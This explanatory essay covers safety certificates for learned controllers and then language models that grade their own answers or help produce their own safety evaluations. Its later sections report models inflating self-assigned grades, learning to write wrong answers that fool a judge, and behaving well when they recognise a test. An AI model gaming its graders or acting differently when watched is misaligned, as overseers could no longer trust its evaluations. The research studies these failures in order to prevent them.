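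Some of the arithmetic is still trusted rather than proved. For speed, the tests on handwritten digits used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the proof kernel cannot reason about. The bit-by-bit model covers 32-bit arithmetic as Lean defines it, but does not show that a given processor behaves the same way. The kernel also does not check code for graphics processors. George and colleagues specify what each of these routines should compute, and where they have only tested a routine, they record its correctness as an assumption.

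## What if the model of the world is learned or wrong?

A verifier proves facts about the equations it receives, but the real machine may follow different ones. In the toy system of the earlier sections, the model was dx/dt = x + u, and the successful training run produced the controller u = −1.048x and the certificate V = 0.816x². Suppose the real machine follows dx/dt = 1.1x + u. With the same controller, this becomes dx/dt = 0.052x, so the state drifts away from the target unless it starts exactly there. The proof is still correct for the model, and a better solver would not have helped, because the number 1.1 was not in the query.

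Engineers often lack trustworthy equations for how the world behaves, so they estimate them from recorded data. The system's model of the world is then learned, as are its behaviour and the evidence that it is safe.

### Learning the model, the barrier and the policy in turn

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, present CRABS, an algorithm that learns all three. Their aim is a machine that learns by trial and error without entering an unsafe state even once, including during training. CRABS starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, then repeats four steps:

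1. Collect data with a noisy version of the current policy.
2. Train several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Train a barrier function for the current policy, using those predictions.
4. Adjust the policy to earn more reward while the barrier function still certifies it.

The prediction networks learn only from recorded next states. The barrier's loss does not affect them, so training cannot make a policy look safe by distorting the predictions. But the predictions can still be wrong, and CRABS has several safeguards against that.

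The networks start from different random values and are trained on the data in different batches, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. CRABS treats every network's prediction as possible, and even the worst predicted state must stay inside the barrier function's boundary. Larger differences between predictions therefore shrink the certified region, which can grow again as data accumulate. A penalty for removing states certified in the previous round also encourages growth.

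During data collection, CRABS tries several noisy actions and takes one only if its predicted next states stay inside the boundary. If none qualifies, it uses the certified policy. The check matters because some states are not yet unsafe but will inevitably become so, such as when a pole is still above the horizontal but falling too fast to stop.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated pendulum and cart tasks with two to four state variables. In three of the tasks, the best rewards lie close to the safety limit. Over four runs of each task, CRABS had no violations. The four methods they compared it with had many, including at least 80 unsafe runs on a simple pendulum and several hundred on harder tasks. One of those methods, ordinary reinforcement learning, earned more reward than CRABS on two tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced CRABS's learned barrier function with one they wrote by hand,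 it too had many violations.

The comparison partly reflects the information each method was given. CRABS receives the unsafe set in advance, whereas the other methods learn what is unsafe from examples of failure. Luo and Ma also say they offer no formal guarantee. Their safety argument requires the true next state to lie within the range of the networks' predictions, and they describe their group of networks as a heuristic for achieving this. Networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. For example, if a pole hits a mechanical stop at an angle that no run has reached, all the networks may predict that it swings smoothly past.

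### Carrying a proof over to the real system

A bound on the model's error can turn a proof about the model into a proof about the machine. Let f be the real motion and φ the learned model of it. Then

∇V · f = ∇V · φ + ∇V · (f − φ).

The last term is at most M times the model error, where M is an upper limit on the steepness of V. If a solver proves that ∇V · φ < −β, and the error is always below β/M, then V falls along the real motion too. In the toy system at x = 1, the model gives dV/dt = −0.078 and V has a slope of 1.632. The proof therefore tolerates an error of up to 0.048 there, but the actual error is 0.1.

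Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, bound the error by comparing each pair of state and action with the nearest sampled pair. They require

K_f·δ + α + K_φ·δ < β/M.

Here δ is the greatest distance from any pair to its nearest sample, and α is the largest error at a sample. K_f and K_φ are the most that the real motion and the learned model can change per unit of distance. The left side therefore allows for the error at the sample and for how much the real motion and the model can each change between the sample and the new pair.

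| Quantity | Path-following vehicle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_φ | 108 | 634 |
| δ | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| α | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Error bound (left side) | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| Permitted error, β/M | 0.0226 | 0.0392 |

Both systems narrowly satisfy the inequality. Software can calculate K_φ from the network's weights, and a solver can check M. But K_f has to come from outside knowledge, because samples alone do not show how sharply an unknown function changes between them. In these experiments, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues calculated K_f from the true equations, which a real user would not have. If the vehicle's K_f were 48 instead of 45, the inequality would fail. The solver's "unsat" would still be correct for the learned model, but it would no longer prove anything about the vehicle.

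The value of δ is also hard to justify. The vehicle has two state variables, within 0.8 of the target, and a control action between −5 and 5. Placing a sample within 0.0001 of every combination would take nearly 5 trillion samples. Sampling only the actions that the final controller chooses would still take about half a billion. For a simpler system with no control action, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues used 9 million samples. However, they had the true equations for all three test systems and found that the certificates were valid for them.

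As in earlier queries, the solver leaves out a small ball around the target. The method covers the ball by assuming the linear approximation of the motion there is already known, and it also assumes measurements without noise.

### Covering every model that fits the data

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* avoids the gaps between samples by assuming more about the equations. The user supplies a library of terms, such as the sine of a pendulum's angle, its velocity and the applied torque, and only their weights are unknown. With exact measurements and enough varied samples, the data determine the weights completely.

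With noisy measurements, many sets of weights fit. Let m be the estimated motion at a state. The estimate is a weighted combination of the recorded measurements, so the true motion is m − Dz, where D contains the unknown measurement errors and z the weights on the samples. If c is an upper limit on the combined size of the errors, the method requires

2∇V · m + s·c²‖∇V‖² + ‖z‖²/s < 0

for some positive number s, which training also adjusts. The last two terms together are at least as large as 2|∇V · Dz|, whatever the errors are, because a square is never negative. V therefore falls for every model that fits the data, including the true one.

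In the pendulum example, the researchers took 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each of two coordinates, which gives c = 0.1. The solver dReal proved the condition outside a small ball around the target. Inside the ball, the method estimates a worst case from dense samples, which is not a strict proof.

More data made certification harder, because c grows with the number of samples. The value of c allows for every error being as large as possible and in the same direction. The method still succeeded with 1,000 samples, where c is about 0.45.

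The user supplies both the noise limit and the library of terms. If the real pendulum has a kind of friction that is missing from the library, the true system may not be among the models covered. The solver can still return "unsat", since the query contains only the models the user allowed.

### Certificates that tolerate disturbances

A designer can also require the certificate to work when the machine ends up slightly away from the predicted next state. For systems that move in steps, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, require

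V(x) − V(y) ≥ ε for every y within a distance r of the predicted next state.

This covers any disturbance or model error that moves the next state by no more than r, even if it changes at every step. If V falls by at least ε₀ per step without disturbances and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it still falls by at least ε₀ − L·r per step with them. A V with a smaller L therefore tolerates larger disturbances if ε₀ stays the same.

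Wang and colleagues compared standard training with three alternatives: limiting L for the whole network, adding L·r to the drop required at each sampled state, and training on the worst nearby states that a gradient search can find. They then used the verifier Marabou to establish how large a disturbance each certificate tolerates. On the pendulum, limiting L raised the tolerated disturbance from 0.0015 to 0.0084. The next table gives the results for docking a spacecraft, including simulated runs in which the disturbances were either random or chosen to raise V.

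| Training method | Proved tolerance | Success, chosen disturbances up to 0.03 | Success, chosen disturbances up to 0.05 | Success, random disturbances up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% | 100% |
| Limit on L | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Larger required drop | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Worst nearby states | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% | 100% |

Random disturbances revealed no difference between the four controllers, but two of them failed in most runs under the largest chosen disturbances. The better controllers also withstood much larger disturbances in simulation than the proved tolerances. Wang and colleagues leave errors in the sensors and the controller's output to future work. As with the noise limit, someone has to know that the real disturbances stay below r.

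### Random dynamics

Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no useful upper limit, but an engineer may know how likely they are. A certificate can then bound the probability of harm, as in the monitoring method of Cao, Wu and colleagues. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, survey *supermartingale certificates*, which do this for systems that move in steps. To prove that a system stays safe with a probability of at least 99%, V must meet four conditions:

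- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 100 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever V(x) ≤ 100, the average of V over the possible next states is at most V(x).

For a general safety probability p, 1/(1 − p) replaces 100.

To derive the 1% bound, we record V at each step of one run. If V reaches 100 or more, we record 100 from that step on. Before then, the fourth condition prevents the record from rising on average, and afterwards the record is constant. The record is therefore a *supermartingale*, a random process whose expected next value is never above its current value.

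The record starts at 1 or less, so its average over all possible runs is at most 1 after any number of steps. Let q be the probability that V has reached 100 by then. Those runs contribute 100q to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, because V is never negative. So 100q ≤ 1, and q is at most 1%. A run cannot enter the unsafe set without V reaching 100, so the chance of ever entering it is also at most 1%.

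For example, suppose V starts at 1, and at each step doubles with probability 1/3 or halves with probability 2/3. Its average next value equals its current value, so the fourth condition only just holds. To pass 100, V must at some point have doubled seven more times than it has halved, and the chance of this is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%.

The bound depends on the assumed probabilities. If the real chance of doubling is 40%, the chance that V passes 100 rises to about 6%. If the real chance of doubling is 50%, V is certain to pass 100 eventually. Chatterjee and colleagues assume that the distribution of disturbances is known.

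The fourth condition is also hard to check, because there is no known general formula for the average of a neural network's output over random inputs. The verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells and bounds V in each one. It then checks a stricter condition on a grid of states, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between.

### The function and the process

Neustroev (2026) warns in *The Treachery of Certificates* that even practitioners commonly confuse the function V with the random process used in the proof. V assigns a fixed number to each state. The process in the derivation above is the record, which stops changing once V reaches 100. The values of V along a real run may keep rising after that, because the fourth condition no longer applies. Neustroev adds that one function can produce many supermartingales, depending on how the proof stops, shifts or adjusts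 the process for time.

The mistake can lead to a false safety claim. One certificate in the survey by Chatterjee and colleagues proves that a system reaches a target before it enters the unsafe set. For this certificate, V has to fall on average only outside the target, and the record in the proof drops to zero permanently when the system reaches the target. For example, a system might have three states: a start where V = 1, a target where V = 0 and an unsafe state where V = 200. The system always moves from the start to the target, and then to the unsafe state.

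This V meets every condition of the certificate. The record is 1, 0, 0, and it supports the true claim that the system reaches the target first. But the values of V along the run are 1, 0, 200. Anyone who treats those values as the supermartingale would conclude that the system has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe, when it is certain to. Training would not correct this, since the loss for the fourth condition does not depend on what happens after the system reaches the target.

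In continuous time, the condition applies to the expected rate of change of V instead of its expected next value. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina introduced neural certificates for that case in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*.

### Monitoring and repair

A monitor can work without equations, because it observes the machine itself. In the toy system with the wrong coefficient, V rises as soon as the state leaves the target, so a monitor would catch the error that the solver could not. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses such observations to retrain a policy and its certificate. Its monitor records each visited state that is unsafe or violates a condition of the barrier function, and uses consecutive observations to estimate how fast the barrier function is changing. A second version also predicts how soon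 a violation could occur, given a limit on acceleration.

They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. The drone's policy and barrier function had already been trained with an existing method. The last three columns of the table give shares of time, averaged over 50 new runs after the repair.

| Monitor | Violations found | Outside the unsafe set | Inside the barrier | Condition on the barrier's change met |
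|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Policy only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Policy and certificate | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predictive, best setting for the certificate | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the certificate improved safety more than monitoring the policy alone, even though the basic certificate monitor found fewer violations. The certificate's conditions can fail before the drone reaches an unsafe state, so the monitor can collect states where a correction still helps. The improvement from 93.99% to 99.13% would reduce the time in unsafe states from about 7 seconds to 1 in a two-minute run, the length used for monitoring.

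The repaired barrier function is still wrong. The drone was always inside the barrier but spent 0.87% of the time in unsafe states, so the barrier must enclose some unsafe states. Yu and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee correctness and that a repaired policy could in principle be worse than the original, though they never observed this. They recommend starting with a policy that is already safe at least 90% of the time.

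Monitoring can replace some of the trust in a model because it reveals errors in the states that the machine visits, but it is no substitute for a proof about states the machine has not yet visited. In a second test, with a ship among 32 others, the policy was already safe almost all the time, but its barrier function often violated the conditions it had to meet. Retraining only the barrier function greatly reduced the violations.

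### An unsafe set that is too small

CRABS, the supermartingale certificates and these monitors all take the unsafe set as given. In Zhao and colleagues' steering example, a car is unsafe when it is more than 5 units from its line. If the unsafe set omits a wall 3 units from the line, a barrier function can correctly prove that the car never strays beyond 5 units, but the car can still hit the wall.

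A solver cannot detect that unsafe states have been left out, because omitting them only makes the proof easier. Each unsafe state adds a requirement, such as V(x) ≥ 100, so any certificate that is valid for the full set of unsafe states stays valid when some are omitted. Some certificates that fail for the full set also pass for the smaller one. If the set is empty, V = 1 everywhere meets all four conditions of the supermartingale certificate for any controller.

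The designer does not have to list as unsafe the states from which a crash is unavoidable, because a system that enters one will later enter a listed unsafe state, and the certificate already rules that out. But the list must include every state that is harmful in itself. Better data about the car's motion would not reveal a missing one, because those data don't show what is standing in the car's path.

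Someone has to compare the unsafe set with the actual road, ideally someone with no stake in whether the training succeeds. When training keeps failing, shrinking the unsafe set is one of the easiest ways to obtain a proof.

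## What happens when a language model grades its own answers?

When a language model grades its own answers and then trains on the grades, training changes both its answers and how it grades them, whereas a controller's certificate has to pass a check that training cannot change. Developers train models on their own grades because human grading is slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as summarising an article, have answers that no solver could check.

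### Self-rewarding training

Older training methods fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then froze it, so the grader stayed the same while the language model improved. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model for both jobs. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, then repeated four steps:

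1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the scores are averaged.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% on a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to pick the winner. Its grading also improved without any new human data, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%.

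The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and the score on one set of school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The average answer also became more than twice as long. Since judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, length may account for some of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking.

The model's grading may not improve either. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a later self-rewarding run in which agreement with humans rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, fell to 60.2%, then rose to 61.5%.

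### When the grade is the reward

In Yuan and colleagues' method, a model gains nothing by giving every answer a 5, because tied answers produce no training pair. Africa and Ting removed this protection by using the grade itself as the reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. They used three conditions to separate the effect of producing a grade from the effect of being rewarded for it.

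| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the reward.

As noted earlier, inflating the grade beats honest grading, which earns at most r per round on average, with r below 1. This remains true if each round's reward counts for only γ times as much as the previous round's, for any γ below 1. Always giving a grade of 1 then earns

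1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the most any strategy can earn. Grading honestly once and then giving a grade of 1 for ever earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so even a single honest round is a loss, whatever the value of γ.

This calculation doesn't include the quality of the answer. Once every grade is 1, training also stops correcting the model, because the algorithm compares each reward with a running average of earlier ones and the two are equal. A certificate that is zero everywhere stops training in the same way.

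The proof identifies the best strategy but does not show that training will find it. Training came very close on summaries, where the average grade in the Selfgrade condition exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92. Reward rose well ahead of accuracy during training in that condition, whereas they rose and fell together in the other two. Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, and Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

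In the Honest condition, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55. The reward there depended only on the summary, so the model had no incentive to inflate its grade, but training also did nothing to correct the overconfidence that the 0.55 reflects. Removing the grade from the reward therefore takes away the incentive to inflate it without making it accurate.

Africa and Ting measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores poorly. This may account for some of the 0.55, but it affects both conditions and can't explain the difference between 0.92 and 0.55. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was close to zero or negative.

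### Learning to convince a judge

Most systems use a *judge*, a language model that scores each answer and decides whether to accept it, rather than letting a model award itself a reward directly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a model can also learn during training to exploit the judge.

In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 maths word problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou separately compared the final answers with the known solutions, but kept the results out of training.

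After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy fell from 0.209 to 0.202. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can reason first.

A higher pass rate could mean the judge had become more lenient or the answers had become more convincing. To find out, Zhou gave the original, untrained judge answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly set out, but contained arithmetic errors.

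In another test, Zhou kept the algorithm and data but rewarded answers for matching the known solution. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval. A model does not always learn how to get that approval, though. With Gemma-3-12B as both author and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs but not in the other two.

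### Why the gap is largest where the model is weakest

Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The pass rate p counts accepted answers of both kinds:

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Subtracting a gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t).

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, which gives p = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716. This matches the measured value.

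Training against the judge raises f, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The same judge overstates a weak model's accuracy much more than a strong one's, because the weak model gives more wrong answers. If the judge accepts 97% of right answers (t = 0.97) and 90% of wrong ones (f = 0.9), the gap between its score and the true accuracy is 0.71 for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 0.06 for one that is right 90% of the time.

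The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. No experiment could violate this bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments show how close training brings the gap to the bound.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, maths without reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8B model, maths without reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
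| 4B model, maths with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the gap is negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. A small gap can occur even with a poor judge. In the third row, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

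### Why more judges did not help

One possible remedy is to use a better judge, or several. Zhou gave the answers to judges that were not used in training, and to a panel of three that accepted an answer only if all three accepted it. The table gives false-positive rates for one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the author's own model) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
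| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.44 | 0.55 |

If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. It actually accepted 55%, only slightly less than the 57% that Llama accepted alone.

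Zhou's explanation is that none of these judges has a correct answer to compare with, so each responds to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then so is a panel that requires a unanimous or majority vote, or one that uses any other rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, so panels using any of these rules become more likely to accept them.

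Including the three-judge panel in the reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to give answers that all three judges accepted. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The effect carried over to a 14B judge outside the panel, whose false-positive rate rose from 0.56 to 0.85.

Panels provide less evidence than their size suggests even when nobody has trained against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make mistakes on the same items. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as

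n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For ten judges based on five small open models, ρ was 0.206, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

More capable judges made fewer mistakes but were more likely to make the same ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models that share a developer or architecture.

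Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Greater independence therefore does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap on a small set of examples with trusted labels before choosing how to combine the votes.

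### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer. The judge still sees the candidate answer, and accepts it only if the two final answers match exactly.

On the sample of 128 problems, this cut the false-positive rate to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted. Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had given its own worked equally well. When Zhou only instructed the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject when uncertain, the rate was 0.719. On all 1,319 problems, the version that hid the candidate answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

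The answer-first check also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The check prevented gaming, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

Zhou attributes the improvement to *anchoring*, the tendency of a judge that sees an answer first to be drawn towards it. More room to reason may also have contributed. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), whereas the judge in the Gemma experiment that solved each problem before seeing the proposed answer could write 2,048 and had reasoning switched on. Both explanations favour having the judge work out the answer itself, but the experiments do not establish how much of the benefit comes from doing this first.

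### When judge and author make the same mistakes

Zhou also gives a reason to expect a low false-positive rate. If the candidate doesn't influence the judge's own answer, the judge accepts a wrong candidate only when it makes the same mistake itself. Therefore

f ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the author got wrong. With s = 0.93, f is at most 0.07. The measured rate was lower still because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. The rate of 0.719 for the judge told to solve the problem itself is ten times the limit, so that judge either let the candidate steer its working or did not do the working at all.

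The inequality does not require the judge and author to make different mistakes, but s may be much lower than the judge's overall accuracy, because the judge may fail on the same problems as the author. In an extreme case, each is right on 93% of problems and they make identical mistakes on the rest. The judge then accepts every wrong answer, so s is zero.

A judge that is right on 93% of all problems can wrongly accept answers on at most 7% of them. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is therefore at most 0.07, however much the mistakes overlap. The false-positive rate has no such limit. In the worst case, all the judge's mistakes coincide with the author's:

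| Author's accuracy | Worst-case false-positive rate | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.07 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.07 |
| 93% | 100% | 0.07 |

The answer-first method keeps the average score roughly right, but it may miss most of the remaining errors when a strong model wrote the answers. Safety checks are usually meant to catch those rare errors.

Zhou's main experiment hardly tests this case. The same model answered the questions and judged the answers, but it had to answer without reasoning and was right 20% of the time, while as a judge it could reason and was right 93% of the time. This left little opportunity for it to make the same mistakes in both roles. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the result.

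The judge also needs to be able to do the task. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each programming problem, and Zhou selected one that the judge accepted, if there was any. This selection gamed the judge without any training. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, the gap between its verdicts and hidden tests grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the best of 16. Having this judge write its own solution before grading raised the gap to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8B judge, the same change reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

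### Do models prefer their own output?

A judge may also favour an answer because the same model wrote it. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes one way to measure this. If GPT-4 gives its own summary an average score of 3 and a summary by Claude 2 a score of 2, Claude 2's share of the total is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. A share of 0.5 would mean no preference. This measure alone cannot distinguish bias from a real difference in quality.

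An experiment on job applications controlled for the quality of the content and found that models still preferred résumés they had written themselves, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The revised version simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants, as FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* reports.

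Self-preference is a reason to choose a judge from a different model family, but it explains little of what Zhou found. Gemma accepted 92% of the wrong answers that Qwen had learned to write, slightly more than Qwen's own judge did. Changing the judge avoids any preference a model has for its own writing, but the new judge may still find the same wrong answers plausible.

### When self-grading improves performance

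Self-grading can work when the grades are accurate enough initially. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers, using its own grades of its answers. At the start, these grades agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. After three rounds, the share of good answers had risen from 89.9% to 92.2%.

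They then flipped some of the correct grades and compared ordinary self-rewarding with a version in which the judge was frozen. Both versions have the same first round of training, so the last two columns show how much further the share of good answers fell after that round.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Total change over three rounds (points) | Further fall, judge changes | Further fall, judge frozen |
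|---|---|---|---|
| 84.8% (no flipped grades) | +2.3 | – | – |
| 80.6% | +0.3 | – | – |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | 48.8 | 6.0 |

With a frozen judge, most of the damage from bad grades came in the first round. When the judge changed along with the model writing the answers, the damage kept growing, because training on bad grades also made the next round of grades worse. Freezing the judge limits this feedback, but it would not have stopped the gaming in Zhou's experiment, where wrong answers also became more convincing to the original judge.

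This may help explain why self-grading helped in one study and failed in the other. Before training, Zhou's judge was correct about 48% of the time, well below the level at which performance began to fall in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and colleagues stress that the critical level depends on the model and the task, so a developer cannot assume that 80% is a safe threshold for its own system.

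High agreement can also be misleading. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with GPT-5 on about 89.9% of the initial answers, since that many were good, compared with 84.8% for the real judge. Yet it could not have told good answers from bad. A developer therefore needs to check the false-positive rate as well.

Even successful self-training tends to level off. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, trained a 7B maths model on answers it had labelled itself. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further training helped little or did harm. The researchers suggest that errors in the labels had built up. They also warn that rewarding the most common answer, a popular substitute for a judge, can reinforce a mistake the model makes consistently.

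### Larger models and tasks without known answers

Africa and Ting, Zhou and Zhu and colleagues trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have. Larger models get more answers right, which leaves less room for a gap between their grades and their accuracy on any given task. But people also give them harder tasks, and accuracy is low again on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

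These researchers could detect gaming because they had answers or scores from outside the training loop. Zhou's remedy also works only when final answers can match exactly. Two good summaries of an article rarely use the same words, so a judge can't check a summary by writing its own and looking for a match. Zhou suggests judges could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of executable tests, but leaves this to future work.

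On open-ended tasks, giving the judge something to check answers against can help more than choosing a stronger judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the worst judge with the source document had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

A *rubric*, an explicit list of criteria, can help too. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone might mislead them. With a rubric, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.75 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.36 to 0.75. But the answers were fixed in advance, and a model trained against the rubric might learn to write answers that appear to meet its criteria.

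## What happens when a language model helps produce its own safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation has to describe how a model behaves across many situations, while a grade covers a single answer. The evaluation needs tests, software to run them and a way to interpret the results. Developers now use language models for much of this work, and the model they use may be the one being evaluated or a closely related one.

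| The model's part | Example | How training can reach the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It writes tests or scores the results | One model invents conversations that tempt another to lie | When developers train on the tests, or use the scores to choose a training method |
| It runs, repairs or analyses test software | A model searches test records for incidents | Indirectly, when habits learned on other tasks, such as accepting a partial solution, carry over |
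| Its own words are the evidence | A monitor reads the model's written reasoning | Directly, when the reward depends on those words |

In the first two cases a model need not earn any reward for a favourable result, unlike the self-graded models of the previous section.

### Tests that a model writes

An early demonstration was *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues (2022). They had language models write test questions and filter out the poor ones, then asked crowdworkers to check what remained. The method produced 154 sets of questions, and the crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the answer labels.

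People can check the questions the model writes, but this does not show them which questions are missing. If the model writes nothing about some kind of misbehaviour, the evaluation will overlook that misbehaviour even if every question passes review. Leaving unsafe states out of a controller's specification causes the same problem.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of real situations, but recognises a share w of the tests and behaves well in all of those. The measured rate is then (1 − w)m. If m is 5% and w is 80%, the measured rate is 1%, and adding more tests of the same kind only makes that 1% estimate more precise.

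*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticises Anthropic for relying on synthetic tests as evidence that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was safe, without studying evaluation awareness in depth. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR was confident in this partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

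### Automated researchers and audits

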